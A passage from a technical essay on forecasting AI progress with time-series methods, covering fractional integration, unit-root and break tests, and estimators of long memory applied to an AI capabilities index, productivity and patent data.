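**The central forecast.** When d is below 1, the forecast starts near the latest value and bends back towards the trend line. At d = 1 it runs parallel to the line, and above 1 it moves further away. If the whole of GPT-5.5 Pro's 1.6-point lead over the trend were a new shock, the rise in the forecast for April 2029, six half-years later, would be:

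- 0.2 points at d = 0.4
- 0.9 points at d = 0.8
- 1.6 points at d = 1
- 2.5 points at d = 1.2

Unlike a first-order autoregression or a random walk, a fractional model also takes account of how long a deviation has lasted. Setting the next shock to zero in the fractional difference gives the forecast of the next deviation. For d = 0.4 it is

0.4x_T + 0.12x_(T−1) + 0.064x_(T−2) + 0.0416x_(T−3) + …

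With long memory, a deviation that has already lasted two years is likely to last longer than a new one. If the index was on trend until the latest reading put it 1.6 points ahead, the forecast for the next half-year is 0.6 points ahead. If it was 1.6 points ahead at each of the last four readings, the forecast is 1.0 points ahead.

**The forecast interval.** The deviation h periods ahead depends partly on shocks that have already happened and partly on h shocks that have not. The unknown part is

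e_(T+h) + ψ_1e_(T+h−1) + … + ψ_(h−1)e_(T+1)

The shocks are independent, so with known parameters

forecast variance = σ²(1 + ψ_1² + … + ψ_(h−1)²)

where σ² is the variance of one shock. For four steps at d = 0.8, the sum is 1 + 0.64 + 0.52 + 0.45 = 2.61. Its square root is 1.62, so the forecast's standard deviation is 1.62 times its one-step value. The same calculation gives these ratios for other values of d:

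| d | 1 step | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 7.53 |

Since ψ_j behaves like j^(d−1), its square behaves like j^(2d−2). Below d = 0.5 these squares have a finite sum, so the interval approaches a maximum width. At d = 0.4, for example, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.44 times its one-step value. Above d = 0.5 the variance grows in proportion to h^(2d−1), so doubling a long horizon raises the standard deviation by 23% at d = 0.8, 41% at d = 1 and 62% at d = 1.2. At exactly d = 0.5 the variance grows without limit but very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon.

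A shock size of 4 points per half-year, close to the random-walk estimate for the ECI, gives 95% ranges for mid-2028 of ±7.8 points at d = 0, ±8.9 at 0.4, ±12.7 at 0.8, ±15.7 at 1 and ±19.5 at 1.2. These original calculations assume that the forecaster knows the slope and the shock size, so the ranges are much narrower than the ±27.9 calculated earlier for the random walk, which allows for errors in both. Over two years, raising d from 0.8 to 1 widens the range modestly, but raising it from 0.4 to 1.2 more than doubles the range.

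### Why an AI series might have long memory

Ito (2017) acknowledges in *Long Memory and Fractional Differencing* that scientists can find fractional models hard to interpret. Theorists have found several mechanisms that make shocks fade as a power of time, though few processes seem to require this pattern. Applying any of these mechanisms to AI is conjecture.

**Aggregation.** Clive Granger showed in 1980 that adding up many short-memory series can produce a long-memory total. Suppose an index is the sum of three independent components with equal variance, which retain 50%, 90% and 99% of each deviation from one period to the next. The index's autocorrelation is the average of the three, which is 0.80 at lag 1, 0.42 at lag 10 and 0.20 at lag 50. A single autoregression with the same lag-1 autocorrelation would fall to 0.10 at lag 10 and almost zero at lag 50. The index's autocorrelation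 drops quickly at first because the fast components fade, then declines slowly because the slowest component persists.

The sum of three components only resembles long memory, because even the slowest component's deviations eventually fade exponentially. Granger's result requires a very large number of components, with enough of them carrying over nearly all of a deviation from one period to the next. He drew the carry-over shares from a beta distribution with a parameter q, where a higher q makes shares close to 1 rarer. The total then has d = 1 − q/2, so q = 1.2 gives d = 0.4. Hualde and Nielsen state the result for q above 1, which keeps d below 0.5, so aggregation in this form cannot explain values of d from 0.5 to 1.

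Economists have used this argument for price indices, which combine the prices of many goods. According to *Time Series Analysis with Long Memory in View*, Granger and Joyeux's original example was the monthly US index of consumer food prices. The ECI also combines many benchmarks, and progress in mathematics may return to trend faster than progress in coding. But the analogy is loose, because Epoch does not add up benchmark scores and the best score at each date comes from a single model.

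The logarithm of training compute is closer to a true sum. It equals the logarithms of the number of chips, the computing speed achieved per chip and the length of the training run, added together. But Granger's result requires far more than three components. Even where it applies, the total need not follow an ARFIMA model. Hualde and Nielsen cite work by Niels Haldrup and J. Eduardo Vera Valdés, who found that fractionally differencing such a total leaves dependence that no ARMA model matches.

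In William Parke's 1999 model, each shock lasts for a random length of time and then disappears completely. The series has long memory if a few shocks last very long. For d = 0.4, a quarter of shocks must survive one period, 7% must survive four and 2% must survive ten. This could describe AI investment, where a burst of spending on data centres keeps adding computing power for years.

However, Parke's formula also requires that the longer a shock has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. At d = 0.4, the chance of surviving another period rises from 25% at first to 90% after ten periods. Chips do the opposite, because old ones are more likely to be retired than new ones. Training methods may fit better, since one that has survived years of competition is probably hard to replace.

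**Slow diffusion.** A new technique may take years to spread from one developer to others, so the average model's capability could respond slowly to a breakthrough. Diffusion explains the ECI's best score less well, because that score depends on the leading developer and not on how soon others catch up. Diffusion would also make a breakthrough's effect grow over time, at least at first, which resembles d above 1 more than a slow return to trend.

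**Expectations.** Guillaume Chevillon and Sophocles Mavroeidis showed in 2017 that learning can create long memory even if outside shocks don't persist. In their model, people update their expectations using past data, and those expectations then affect the outcome. AI investment could work this way if investors judge future progress by past progress and their spending then speeds up progress. The result depends on how much weight people give old data and how strongly expectations affect the outcome. Neither has an established value for AI.

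Long memory is therefore plausible for AI series, but none of these mechanisms predicts a particular value of d. Occasional breaks in a trend can also produce the same pattern, so finding it would not show what caused it.

### How often Dickey-Fuller tests detect fractional memory

Shocks fade whenever d is below 1, so an ideal unit-root test would reject a unit root as readily at d = 0.8 as at d = 0. In *On the power of Dickey-Fuller tests against fractional alternatives* (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found that the tests have little power against such alternatives. Lee (1994), in *Asymptotic Theory for Long-Memory Time Series*, repeated and extended their simulations and got very similar figures where the two overlapped. Lee's results below are for the test with a constant and a trend, run two-sided at the 5% level. Each entry gives the share of 5,000 simulated series in which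 the test correctly rejected a unit root.

| Observations | d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 58% | 27% | 9% |
| 250 | 91% | 54% | 16% |
| 500 | 99% | 74% | 22% |

With 50 observations and d = 0.9, the test rejects a random walk barely more often than it would if the series really were one. With d = 0.8, it takes about 250 observations to reject a random walk more than half the time, which is 125 years of half-yearly ECI scores.

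The tests are weak only when d is high. When d was below 0.5, they usually rejected the unit root, even in fairly short series. Lee also compared fractional series with first-order autoregressions that had the same lag-one autocorrelation. With 50 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the test rejected the unit root in 84% of the fractional series but only 10% of the autoregressions. This is surprising because the fractional series are much more persistent at long lags. Lee suggested that the basic test responds mainly to the lag-one autocorrelation, and that adding lagged changes to the regression might reverse the result.

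Simulations of several unit-root tests gave a less favourable result in Yadav and Smith's *The Size And The Power Of Unit Root Tests Against Fractional Alternatives*. The tests had less power against fractional series than against stationary alternatives because of the fractional series' long persistence. This need not conflict with Lee's result, since Lee matched the series by their lag-one autocorrelation and used only tests without lagged changes.

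When d is above 1, the Dickey-Fuller t-statistic in a long series moves upwards, away from its critical value. The usual one-sided test will therefore almost never detect that the effects of shocks grow over time, even though a random-walk interval is too narrow in this case.

The KPSS test can detect stationary long memory in a long enough series, but Lee found that it needs around 1,000 observations to distinguish long memory reliably from short memory with similar short-run autocorrelation.

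These figures also weaken the evidence that the AI patent series, which cover only 39 years, are I(1). If the true value of d were 0.8, a Dickey-Fuller test would fail to reject a unit root about 87% of the time, even with 50 observations. With d = 0.8, a jump in patenting would lose almost half its effect after ten years, whereas the I(1) models treat the effect as permanent.

Dolado and colleagues study the *fractional Dickey-Fuller test*, which is designed for this case. The null hypothesis is still a unit root, but the regression uses a fractional difference of the previous level instead of the level itself, so the alternative is a chosen value of d below 1. The analyst has to supply that value or estimate it from the same data.

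## Estimating the memory parameter from few observations

A forecaster who suspects long memory can estimate d directly instead of testing whether it equals 0 or 1. The estimate depends on the slowest movements of a series, and a short record contains few of them. On the ECI, a standard estimator gives 0.5 using two of these movements and 2.1 using three. The closest published estimates for AI cover 13 years of national productivity and vary almost as much.

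### The periodogram

A series of T values can be written as its average plus a set of waves, the slowest of which completes one cycle over the whole record, the next two cycles, and so on. The wave with j cycles has frequency λ_j = 2πj/T. The *periodogram* measures how much of the series' variation belongs to each wave:

I(λ_j) = [(Σ x_t cos λ_j t)² + (Σ x_t sin λ_j t)²] / (2πT)

The six half-yearly changes in the ECI contain only three waves. These values, like the other ECI calculations below, are original.

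| Cycles over the record | Length of one cycle | Periodogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2.26 |
| 2 | 18 months | 4.70 |
| 3 | 1 year | 0.12 |

At a low frequency λ, the periodogram is on average proportional to λ^(−2d), where d is the memory parameter. Halving the frequency therefore leaves the periodogram unchanged on average at d = 0, raises it by 74% at d = 0.4 and quadruples it at d = 1. Short-run dependence also changes the periodogram, but mainly at higher frequencies, so an analyst can estimate d from the low frequencies without choosing a model for short-run dependence. Statisticians therefore call the method *semiparametric*.

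### The log-periodogram regression

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line. John Geweke and Susan Porter-Hudak proposed in 1983 to fit that line by least squares to the m lowest frequencies:

log I(λ_j) = c − 2d log λ_j + v_j

The *GPH estimate* of d is the slope divided by −2. In a long series, its standard error is π/√(24m), or 0.64/√m. The error v_j has a variance of about π²/6 for any series. With many frequencies, the squared deviations of log λ_j from their average sum to about m, so the slope has variance π²/(6m). Dividing the slope by −2 divides its variance by 4, which gives π²/(24m).

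Hualde and Nielsen note that the theory behind this estimator assumes d between −0.5 and 0.5. For a series that might have a unit root, the usual remedy is to calculate the changes between consecutive observations, estimate d for those changes and add 1. Using changes also removes a linear trend, which would otherwise dominate the result.

For the ECI, the two slowest waves give an estimate of −0.53 for the changes, or 0.47 for the index. Using all three waves gives 2.15. Neither estimate is usable. The first implies that shocks fade, while the second implies that they grow faster than in a random walk. The second also depends almost entirely on the very small third value in the table.

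### Choosing the number of frequencies

Using more frequencies (a larger m) reduces the standard error. But the straight line holds only near zero frequency, and higher frequencies bring in the short-run dependence that the method is supposed to avoid.

A series with no long memory shows the problem. Suppose that half of each deviation carries over to the next period, so that the true d is 0, and that the record has 100 values. Fitting the GPH line to the average shape of the periodogram, without any noise, gives these estimates:

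| Frequencies used | Estimate of d (true value 0) | Standard error, 0.64/√m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the square root of 100) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 40 (100 to the power 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Using 40 frequencies makes the estimate of d more precise but also more misleading. The estimate would typically be more than three standard errors above zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the series has long memory.

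In theory, the number of frequencies, m, that minimizes the average squared error grows in proportion to T^0.8. Hualde and Nielsen warn that in practice this choice often produces so much bias that the estimator is quite useless. The square root of T is a common and more cautious choice. Hualde and Nielsen suggest repeating the estimate with a range of values of m and treating large changes as a sign of bias, but with three frequencies there is hardly a range to try.

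### The local Whittle estimator and its exact version

The *local Whittle estimator*, which Hans Künsch proposed in 1987, uses the same low frequencies differently. For each trial value of d, it multiplies I(λ_j) by λ_j^(2d). At the right value this cancels the power law and leaves numbers that are all about the same size, apart from noise. The estimator picks the d that minimizes

R(d) = log[average of λ_j^(2d) I(λ_j)] − 2d × [average of log λ_j]

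Apart from a constant, R(d) is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the adjusted values to their geometric mean. That ratio is smallest when the values are most nearly equal.

The standard error is 1/(2√m), so GPH has about 1.6 times the variance for the same m. The disadvantage is that a computer has to search for the minimum, and the standard version searches only between −0.5 and 0.5. Programs stop slightly inside those limits, for example at ±0.49, and report that endpoint if the true minimum lies beyond it.

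This happens with the ECI. With the two slowest waves of the changes, R(d) has its minimum at −0.53, so a search limited to values between −0.49 and 0.49 would return −0.49. Adding the third wave moves the minimum to about 0.65, and the same search would return 0.49, the other end of its range.

Shimotsu and Phillips's *Exact local Whittle estimation of fractional integration* (2005) removed those limits. Their estimator takes the fractional difference of the data at each trial d and computes the periodogram of the result, instead of adjusting the periodogram of the original series. It works for both stationary and nonstationary series, with the same standard error, provided the search range for d is no wider than 4.5. Hualde and Nielsen identify its treatment of means and trends as its weak point. An unknown mean can distort the estimate, and Shimotsu published modified versions in 2010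 to handle a mean and a time trend. Any AI series that rises steadily would need one of these versions.

### Robinson's test of a chosen value

Peter Robinson's test, published in 1994, starts from a value of d that the analyst wants to check. The analyst takes the fractional difference at that value, d₀, after allowing for a trend line. If d₀ is right and the shocks are independent, the result should have no autocorrelation. In its simplest form, with r_k for the autocorrelation at lag k and T for the number of differenced values, an equivalent statistic is

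z = √T × (r_1 + r_2/2 + r_3/3 + …) / √(π²/6)

A large negative z suggests that the true d is below d₀, and a large positive z suggests that it is above. In long series z follows the normal distribution even when d₀ is 1, so the test doesn't need special tables like those for the Dickey-Fuller test. Repeating the test for many values of d₀ gives a confidence interval made up of the values it does not reject.

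For the ECI, z is −0.65 at d₀ = 0, −0.49 at d₀ = 1 and −0.51 at d₀ = 2. All three are within the 5% critical values of ±1.96, so the interval includes a fixed trend line, a random walk and a process whose growth rate is a random walk. The normal distribution is a poor approximation for so few values, but no correction would make these statistics informative.

Robinson's test uses the whole series, not only the slow waves, so it is much more precise when its assumptions hold. The corresponding standard error for d is about 0.78/√T. However, the analyst has to model the short run. Allowing for one short-run parameter, in a flexible form that Peter Bloomfield proposed in 1973, raises the standard error to about 1.25/√T. Hualde and Nielsen warn that, because the test does not require the analyst to estimate the model, there may be no residuals for checking its fit.

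### Thirteen years of productivity

Škare, Porada-Rochoń and Veselica Celić (2025) applied GPH and local Whittle to *total factor productivity*, the part of a country's output that its capital and labour do not account for. They covered 23 countries and divided the record into six eras. One of these, the "AI era" from 2010 to 2022, has 13 annual values per country. The average d for that era is 1.730 by GPH and 0.133 by local Whittle.

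These averages describe opposite kinds of behaviour. The share of a shock that remains follows from the impulse weights of a simple fractional series:

| | d = 0.133 | d = 1.730 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 13% | 173% |
| After 10 years | 2% | 624% |
| After 100 years | 0.3% | about 3,200% |

The average local Whittle estimate implies that a shock loses half its effect in less than a year, while the average GPH estimate implies that the effect has no half-life and is still growing after a century. A forecaster could use the first estimate to justify ignoring a jump in productivity, or the second to justify projecting that its effect will grow far beyond its original size.

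Škare and colleagues caution that the sample is short. With 13 values, the square-root rule gives three frequencies. The usual formula then gives a GPH standard error of 0.37, but it assumes many frequencies. Using the actual spread of the logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.82. A 95% range for one country would extend about 1.6 either side of its estimate, wide enough to include both a fixed trend and a random walk for most estimates anyone is likely to get.

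The pandemic hit all 23 countries in 2020, and averaging over them does not remove an error that every estimate shares. The standard error of the average is therefore larger than the roughly 0.17 it would be if the countries were independent.

Two details of the published text suggest that such shared errors may be present, but this is only an inference because the actual calculations may differ from what the text describes.

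The GPH regression as printed omits a factor of 2, so the slope on log frequency is −d instead of −2d. If Škare and colleagues ran it that way, every GPH estimate is twice what it should be, and correcting them lowers the average for the AI era from 1.730 to 0.865. A shock would then fade with a half-life of about 85 years instead of growing. An unremoved growth trend could produce a similar figure. Thirteen values on a straight line, with no shocks, give d = 0.93 in the correct regression and 1.86 in the printed one.

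In one era the average local Whittle estimate is exactly 0.490, and the value −0.490 appears repeatedly elsewhere. A search limited to ±0.49 would return these values if it found no minimum inside that range. If 0.490 is the highest value allowed, the average can equal 0.490 only if every country's estimate is at the limit. Such estimates would not measure d, and averages that include them would have little meaning.

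Limits of this kind would also explain part of the disagreement between the two methods. A local Whittle search that cannot go above 0.49 cannot find a unit root, however strong the evidence for one, unless the analyst differences the series first. With three frequencies, its standard error would be about 0.64, so estimates would often hit one of the limits. Using all six frequencies available from 13 annual values would reduce the standard error only to 0.34.

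The label "AI era" could also mislead, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and these data end just as widespread use of such systems began. Better estimates from the same years would still describe productivity in the 2010s, not the effect of current AI.

### Longer records of productivity

More than a century of data reduces the sampling error, but the estimate still depends on the method. *Productivity and GDP* (Gil-Alana, Solarin and Gupta, 2021) applies Robinson's method to 130 annual values, from 1890 to 2019, for each of 23 countries and the euro area.

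When they assumed independent shocks, they found no total factor productivity series with d significantly below 1. When they allowed for short-run autocorrelation, six countries had values significantly below 1:

- Chile: 0.21
- Denmark: 0.56
- Netherlands: 0.57
- Germany: 0.61
- Austria: 0.70
- New Zealand: 0.73

For most of the others, the test still did not reject a unit root. By the formulas above, the standard error for 130 values is about 0.07 with independent shocks and 0.11 with one short-run parameter, too small to plausibly explain Chile's fall to 0.21. One model attributes the persistence to d and the other attributes it partly to short-run dependence, and 130 years of data are consistent with both.

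Boljunčić (2026), in *Measuring Stochastic Cycles in Productivity*, applied GPH to the same 23 countries, using 133 annual values of total factor productivity up to 2022. His regression has the standard form, including the factor of 2, and gives an average d of 1.125, ranging from 0.993 for Ireland to 1.407 for Mexico. That average is much lower than the 1.730 for the AI era and fairly close to half of it, which is at least consistent with the missing factor.

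His figures are hard to use beyond that because he reports neither the number of frequencies nor any standard errors. If he used 11 frequencies, the square-root choice, the formula gives a standard error of 0.19, so Ireland's estimate of 0.993 is indistinguishable from 1. He nevertheless classifies Irish productivity as mean-reverting and the other 22 series as non-stationary. He also does not describe removing the growth trend. In his version of the regression, a straight line with no shocks gives d = 1 exactly, so estimates near 1 could come largely from growth. His other tests do not resolve this. For Australia, the ADF test rejects a unit root at the 1% level, KPSS rejects stationarity, and GPH gives 1.204.

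The two studies also disagree about which measure of productivity has the longer memory. For *labour productivity*, output per unit of labour, Boljunčić's average d is only 0.767, and all 23 estimates are below 1. Gil-Alana and colleagues found a d significantly below 1 only for Australia, at 0.14 or 0.25 depending on the model, and values significantly above 1 for 14 series. The data cover somewhat different years, but a gap this large is probably due more to the methods and the treatment of trends.

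Quarterly American data give intermediate estimates. Gil-Alana and Mendi (2005), in *Fractional integration in total factor productivity*, examined several measures of productivity for 1964 to 2002 and found d between 0.5 and 1, so shocks fade but the variance keeps growing. Among the components, output behaved like a unit-root series, while capital had a d well above 1, possibly as high as 2.

Those results are hard to reconcile. In logarithms, total factor productivity is output minus weighted capital and labour. A difference between series normally has the highest d among them, so productivity should be at least as persistent as capital unless the most persistent parts cancel out. Those parts may cancel, or the estimates may be less exact than they look.

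Caporale and Gil-Alana (2009) studied a related series, output per person, in *Long Memory in US Real Output per Capita*. They had well over 200 quarterly values, from 1948 to 2008, but their results also varied substantially with the technique. In their parametric models, shocks faded only when they allowed the disturbances to be weakly autocorrelated.

A long enough record can at least rule out the simplest models. Mayoral (2005), in *Further evidence on the statistical properties of Real GNP*, used 133 years of American national product and rejected both a unit root and trend-stationarity. She took this to mean that neither model describes the data well, and went on to consider fractional d and structural breaks. Her two rejections rest on tests with high power, unlike the same outcome from seven ECI scores.

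### Patent and trademark applications

Monthly data on American patents and trademarks provide an even longer series, but they cover all technologies, not just AI. Daizadeh (2021), in *Leveraging latent persistency in United States patent and trademark applications*, analysed 472 months, from September 1977 to December 2016. He measured memory by the *Hurst exponent* H, which he calculated as 0.5 plus the estimated d.

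Daizadeh computed H for the opening months and recomputed it each time he added a month. For both the patent and trademark series, H started around 0.5 and rose to about 1. Most of the rise for patents came in the 1980s, while the rise for trademarks was over by 1983. He suggested that higher research spending and new patent laws, such as the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, had made innovation more persistent.

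The data are long enough for a useful estimate, since local Whittle with 21 frequencies would have a standard error of 0.11. But H appears to level off at 1 because the method cannot give a higher value. His own stationarity checks found that both series needed one round of differencing, which corresponds to d = 1, or H = 1.5. An H near 1 therefore means only that d is at least about 0.5, much as a local Whittle estimate of 0.49 would.

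The timing is also doubtful evidence that the economy changed. The early values of H come from very few months, and each later value includes more of the growth in applications that began in the 1980s. A growth trend left in the data raises the estimated d even if shocks fade as quickly as before. A better test of his explanation would remove the trend and estimate d separately for the decades before and after 1990, using a method that allows d above 0.5.

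### How many observations a useful estimate needs

An estimate of d is useful to a forecaster if it is precise enough to distinguish shocks that fade slowly from shocks that are permanent. Its standard error must be at most half the distance between the two values of d being compared. Distinguishing 0.8 from 1 therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.1, and the formulas then give the number of observations needed.

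| True d, to be told from 1 | Standard error needed | Robinson's method, independent shocks | Robinson's method, one short-run parameter | Local Whittle, m = √T | GPH, m = √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 25 | 16 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 61 | 156 | 625 | 1,764 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 244 | 621 | 10,000 | 27,225 |

These figures are minimums, because a gap of two standard errors gives only about an even chance of rejecting d = 1 at the 5% level. The first row is especially optimistic because the formulas fail with few frequencies. With the four frequencies that 16 observations provide, the local Whittle standard error is closer to 0.5 than to 0.25.

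Using T^0.8 frequencies would reduce the requirement for d = 0.8 to 56 observations for local Whittle and 107 for GPH. But these smaller samples are adequate only if the analyst knows that short-run dependence is negligible, as the earlier example with 100 observations and a bias of 0.37 shows.

As with unit-root tests, recording the series more often adds little. For 13 years of annual data, the three slowest waves have cycles of 13, 6.5 and 4.3 years. Monthly data would raise the square-root choice to 12 frequencies, but the nine additional waves all have cycles shorter than four years, the shortest being about 13 months.

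At two readings a year, the ECI would reach 61 observations in 2053, which would be enough only under the most favourable assumption, that shocks are independent. Local Whittle with the square-root rule would need data until 2335.

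## Breaks in the trend that look like persistence

The trend itself may change while an analyst waits for a longer record. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend at some date. If an analyst fits one straight line to a series whose trend bends, the deviations stay on one side of the line for years, and the usual tests wrongly indicate permanent shocks or long memory. In the ECI, the second half of 2024 matters more than any other half-year. The random walk's standard error for mid-2028 ranges from 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on how a forecaster treats that period.

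### How a bent trend passes for a unit root

The economist Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests usually fail to reject a unit root when a series is stationary around a trend with a single break, and more data does not solve the problem.

Suppose an index follows a trend that steepens by 3.6 points per half-year midway through the record, and its deviations from this bent line are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. No shock lasts into the next half-year, so the true carry-over φ is 0. A single straight line fitted to the whole record runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle. If the record has T half-years and the slope changes by δ, this misfit adds about δ²T²/192 to the variance of the deviations, so it grows as the record lengthens while the real shocks stay the same size. The table gives original approximations for a Dickey-Fuller test with a constant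 and a trend.

| Length of record | Apparent carry-over φ | Test statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.70 | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| 20 years | 0.91 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| 40 years | 0.98 | −1.0 | −3.5 |

With forty years of data, the index looks almost exactly like a random walk, even though none of its shocks lasts beyond one reading. A one-time jump in level is less misleading, because the error in the fitted trend does not grow as the series gets longer.

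### Perron's test for a known date

Perron's remedy was to put the break into the trend before testing. Let B be the date of the break, and let D_t be 0 up to that date and 1 afterwards. The analyst fits

y_t = a + bt + cD_t + g(t − B)D_t + u_t

where c is the jump in level and g is the change in slope. An analyst who expects only one kind of change leaves out the other term. The second step is a Dickey-Fuller regression on the residuals. The null hypothesis also allows for a break, so the test compares a random walk that jumped or changed its drift once with a broken trend to which the series returns.

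The extra terms let the trend follow the data more closely, which makes any series look more stationary. Perron therefore calculated stricter critical values, which depend on where the break falls in the record.

He applied the test to 14 American economic series that Cornwall and colleagues later used as a benchmark. He rejected a unit root in 11 of them after allowing for a drop in level at the 1929 crash. He also rejected one in quarterly national output since the Second World War, after allowing for slower growth following the 1973 oil shock. On this account, the effects of ordinary recessions faded, and only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had permanent effects.

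That conclusion assumes that the two events came from a different distribution than the other shocks. The data cannot establish this, because a large enough shock from the usual distribution would look the same.

### Choosing the date from the data

Perron knew the history of the series before he picked his dates. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that this was a form of data mining, and they built the search for a date into the test. Their regression is

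Δy_t = α + δt + γy_(t−1) + cD_t + g(t − B)D_t + e_t

with past changes added if necessary. The analyst runs it for every possible break date, usually leaving out those near the ends of the record, and keeps the date that gives the lowest statistic for γ, the one least favourable to a unit root.

The lowest of many statistics will often be low by chance. With ten unrelated tests, each with a 5% risk of a false rejection, the chance of at least one false rejection is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates are closely related, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still large. These are the 5% critical values for very long series, with Perron's values for a break at the midpoint:

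| Break allowed for | Known date | Date chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.41 | – |
| Jump in level | −3.76 | −4.80 |
| Change in slope | −3.96 | −4.42 |
| Both | −4.24 | −5.08 |

Zivot and Andrews' 10% critical value for a break in both level and slope is −4.82. An analyst who searched for the break date and then used Perron's −4.24 would wrongly reject a unit root well over 10% of the time.

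Zivot and Andrews re-tested Perron's series and found weaker evidence against a unit root in many of them, although the evidence remained strong for several, including real output. The null hypothesis of their test is a unit root with no break, so a random walk with one very large break can lead to a rejection. An analyst might misread that rejection as evidence that the series returns to its trend.

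The ECI example is too short for either version. The Zivot-Andrews regression would fit five coefficients to six changes, leaving one degree of freedom even before the search for a break date. Perron's test can be calculated with separate lines for the first three scores and the last four, but the statistic is −3.8, which does not reach the critical value of about −4.2. Even a statistic beyond that value would mean little, because a line fitted to three equally spaced points always leaves residuals in the proportions 1, −2, 1, so the deviations in the first segment seem to reverse at once, whatever the data.

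### Several breaks

A long series may have more than one break. Jushan Bai and Perron published a method in 1998 that estimates both the number of breaks and their dates. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared deviations from the fitted segments. The analyst then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would, again using critical values that allow for the search over dates.

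The number of possible combinations of breaks grows quickly, but the calculation stays manageable because many combinations share the same segments. A series of 39 annual values has 8,436 ways to place three breaks but only 780 possible segments. A computer can fit each segment once and then find the best combination.

Tests for breaks in a trend generally assume that the deviations within each segment are stationary. If the series is a random walk, they tend to find breaks that do not exist, and in long series they almost always find them. Luis Nunes, Chung-Ming Kuan and Paul Newbold described this problem in 1995. Since a unit-root test also requires knowing about any breaks, each test depends on the result of the other. Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu partly solved this in 2009 with a test for a change in trend that is valid whether or not the deviations have a unit root, though it still needs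 enough data on both sides of the break.

The AI patent series illustrate the circularity. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* runs ADF and KPSS tests, then applies Bai and Perron's test for structural breaks. The breaks fall mostly after 2010, and patenting of AI-enhanced robots in particular accelerates from the early 2010s. The paper links the timing to the spread of AI capabilities into robotics.

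If those breaks are real, Perron's argument undermines the earlier finding that the series are I(1). But some of the breaks may be spurious if the series really are I(1). The data end in 2018, so a break after 2010 leaves at most eight annual values on the new trend, which makes the question harder to settle. AI patenting has clearly grown in either case, but it is still unclear whether an unusually good year should raise the forecast for later years.

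### Occasional breaks and long memory

Breaks can also look like long memory. Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue (2001) considered a series equal to a level plus independent noise. In each period, the level has a small probability p of jumping by a random amount with variance σ², and otherwise it stays the same.

Over T periods, the jumps give the sum of the series a variance of about pσ²T³/3. For a series with memory parameter d, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to T^(2d+1). The two variances grow at the same rate if p is proportional to T^(2d−2). At d = 0.5, that makes p proportional to 1/T, so the expected number of jumps, pT, does not depend on the length of the record. A series with a few jumps over its whole history can therefore look like one with d near 0.5, even though the noise around each level has no memory.

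A single jump is enough to mislead the GPH estimator. Take 100 values of independent noise with a jump of two standard deviations in the middle. The jump adds most to the slowest wave and progressively less to faster ones, while the noise contributes equally to all of them. Fitting the GPH line to the average shape of the periodogram gives these original results, next to those from the earlier example in which half of each deviation carries over:

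| Frequencies used | Noise with one jump | Half of each deviation carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The true d is 0 in both columns. As the analyst adds frequencies, the estimate falls if the series has a jump and rises if it has short-run dependence. It would stay about the same if the series had true long memory and no short-run dependence.

Zhongjun Qu's 2011 test makes use of this difference. Its null hypothesis is stationary long memory. The analyst first finds the local Whittle estimate of d from m frequencies, then measures how far each wave departs from the power law that this estimate implies:

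a_j = I(λ_j)λ_j^(2d) / G − 1

where G is the average of I(λ_j)λ_j^(2d). Each departure receives a weight v_j, the logarithm of its frequency minus the average logarithm. Qu's statistic is the largest absolute value that the running total v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + … reaches, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The total over all m frequencies is always zero, because that condition defines the local Whittle estimate. If one power law fits the low and high frequencies equally well, the running total also stays near zero along the way. Breaks give the lowest frequencies too much power, so the running total moves away from zero before returning. A large statistic is therefore evidence that breaks or an unremoved trend caused the apparent long memory, but it does not identify which. The test needs many frequencies, but the ECI's six changes provide only three.

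Clive Granger and Namwon Hyung (2004) studied how much the distinction matters in practice, using the size of daily movements in the S&P 500. A model with occasional breaks fitted the past slightly better than a fractional model but forecast slightly worse, though the difference in forecasts was not significant. They concluded that neglected breaks may cause at least part of the long memory in the series.

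The two models still give different forecasts after a large jump. With long memory, the forecast moves back towards the old level, as in the ECI examples for d = 0.4 and d = 0.8. With a break, the forecast stays at the new level, and only the smaller deviations around that level fade.

### The second half of 2024

The ECI gained 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, about twice its average half-year gain. That gain accounts for 49% of the squared variation in the six changes, and the flat second half of 2023 accounts for another 42%.

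A random walk with drift treats the 12.7 points as an average gain of 6.1 plus a shock of 6.6. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis gives a very different account. It fits one line to record-setting models without reasoning, which rises by 6 points a year, and another to record-setting reasoning models, which rises by 14. When the first reasoning models appeared on 12 September 2024, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first. Reading the gain off these two lines divides it as follows:

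- 1.3 points of progress on the slower line, up to 12 September
- 4.7 points from the jump between the lines
- 4.3 points of progress on the faster line, up to the end of December
- 2.4 points of ordinary deviations, because the June record was below its line and o1 was above its own

If the two lines are right, only 2.4 of the 12.7 points say anything about the size of ordinary shocks.

A forecaster who uses the random walk has at least three ways to treat the gain, each with its own range for mid-2028.

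| Treatment of the 12.7-point gain | Changes used | Forecast | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary shock | All six | 187.0 | 10.8 | ±27.9 |
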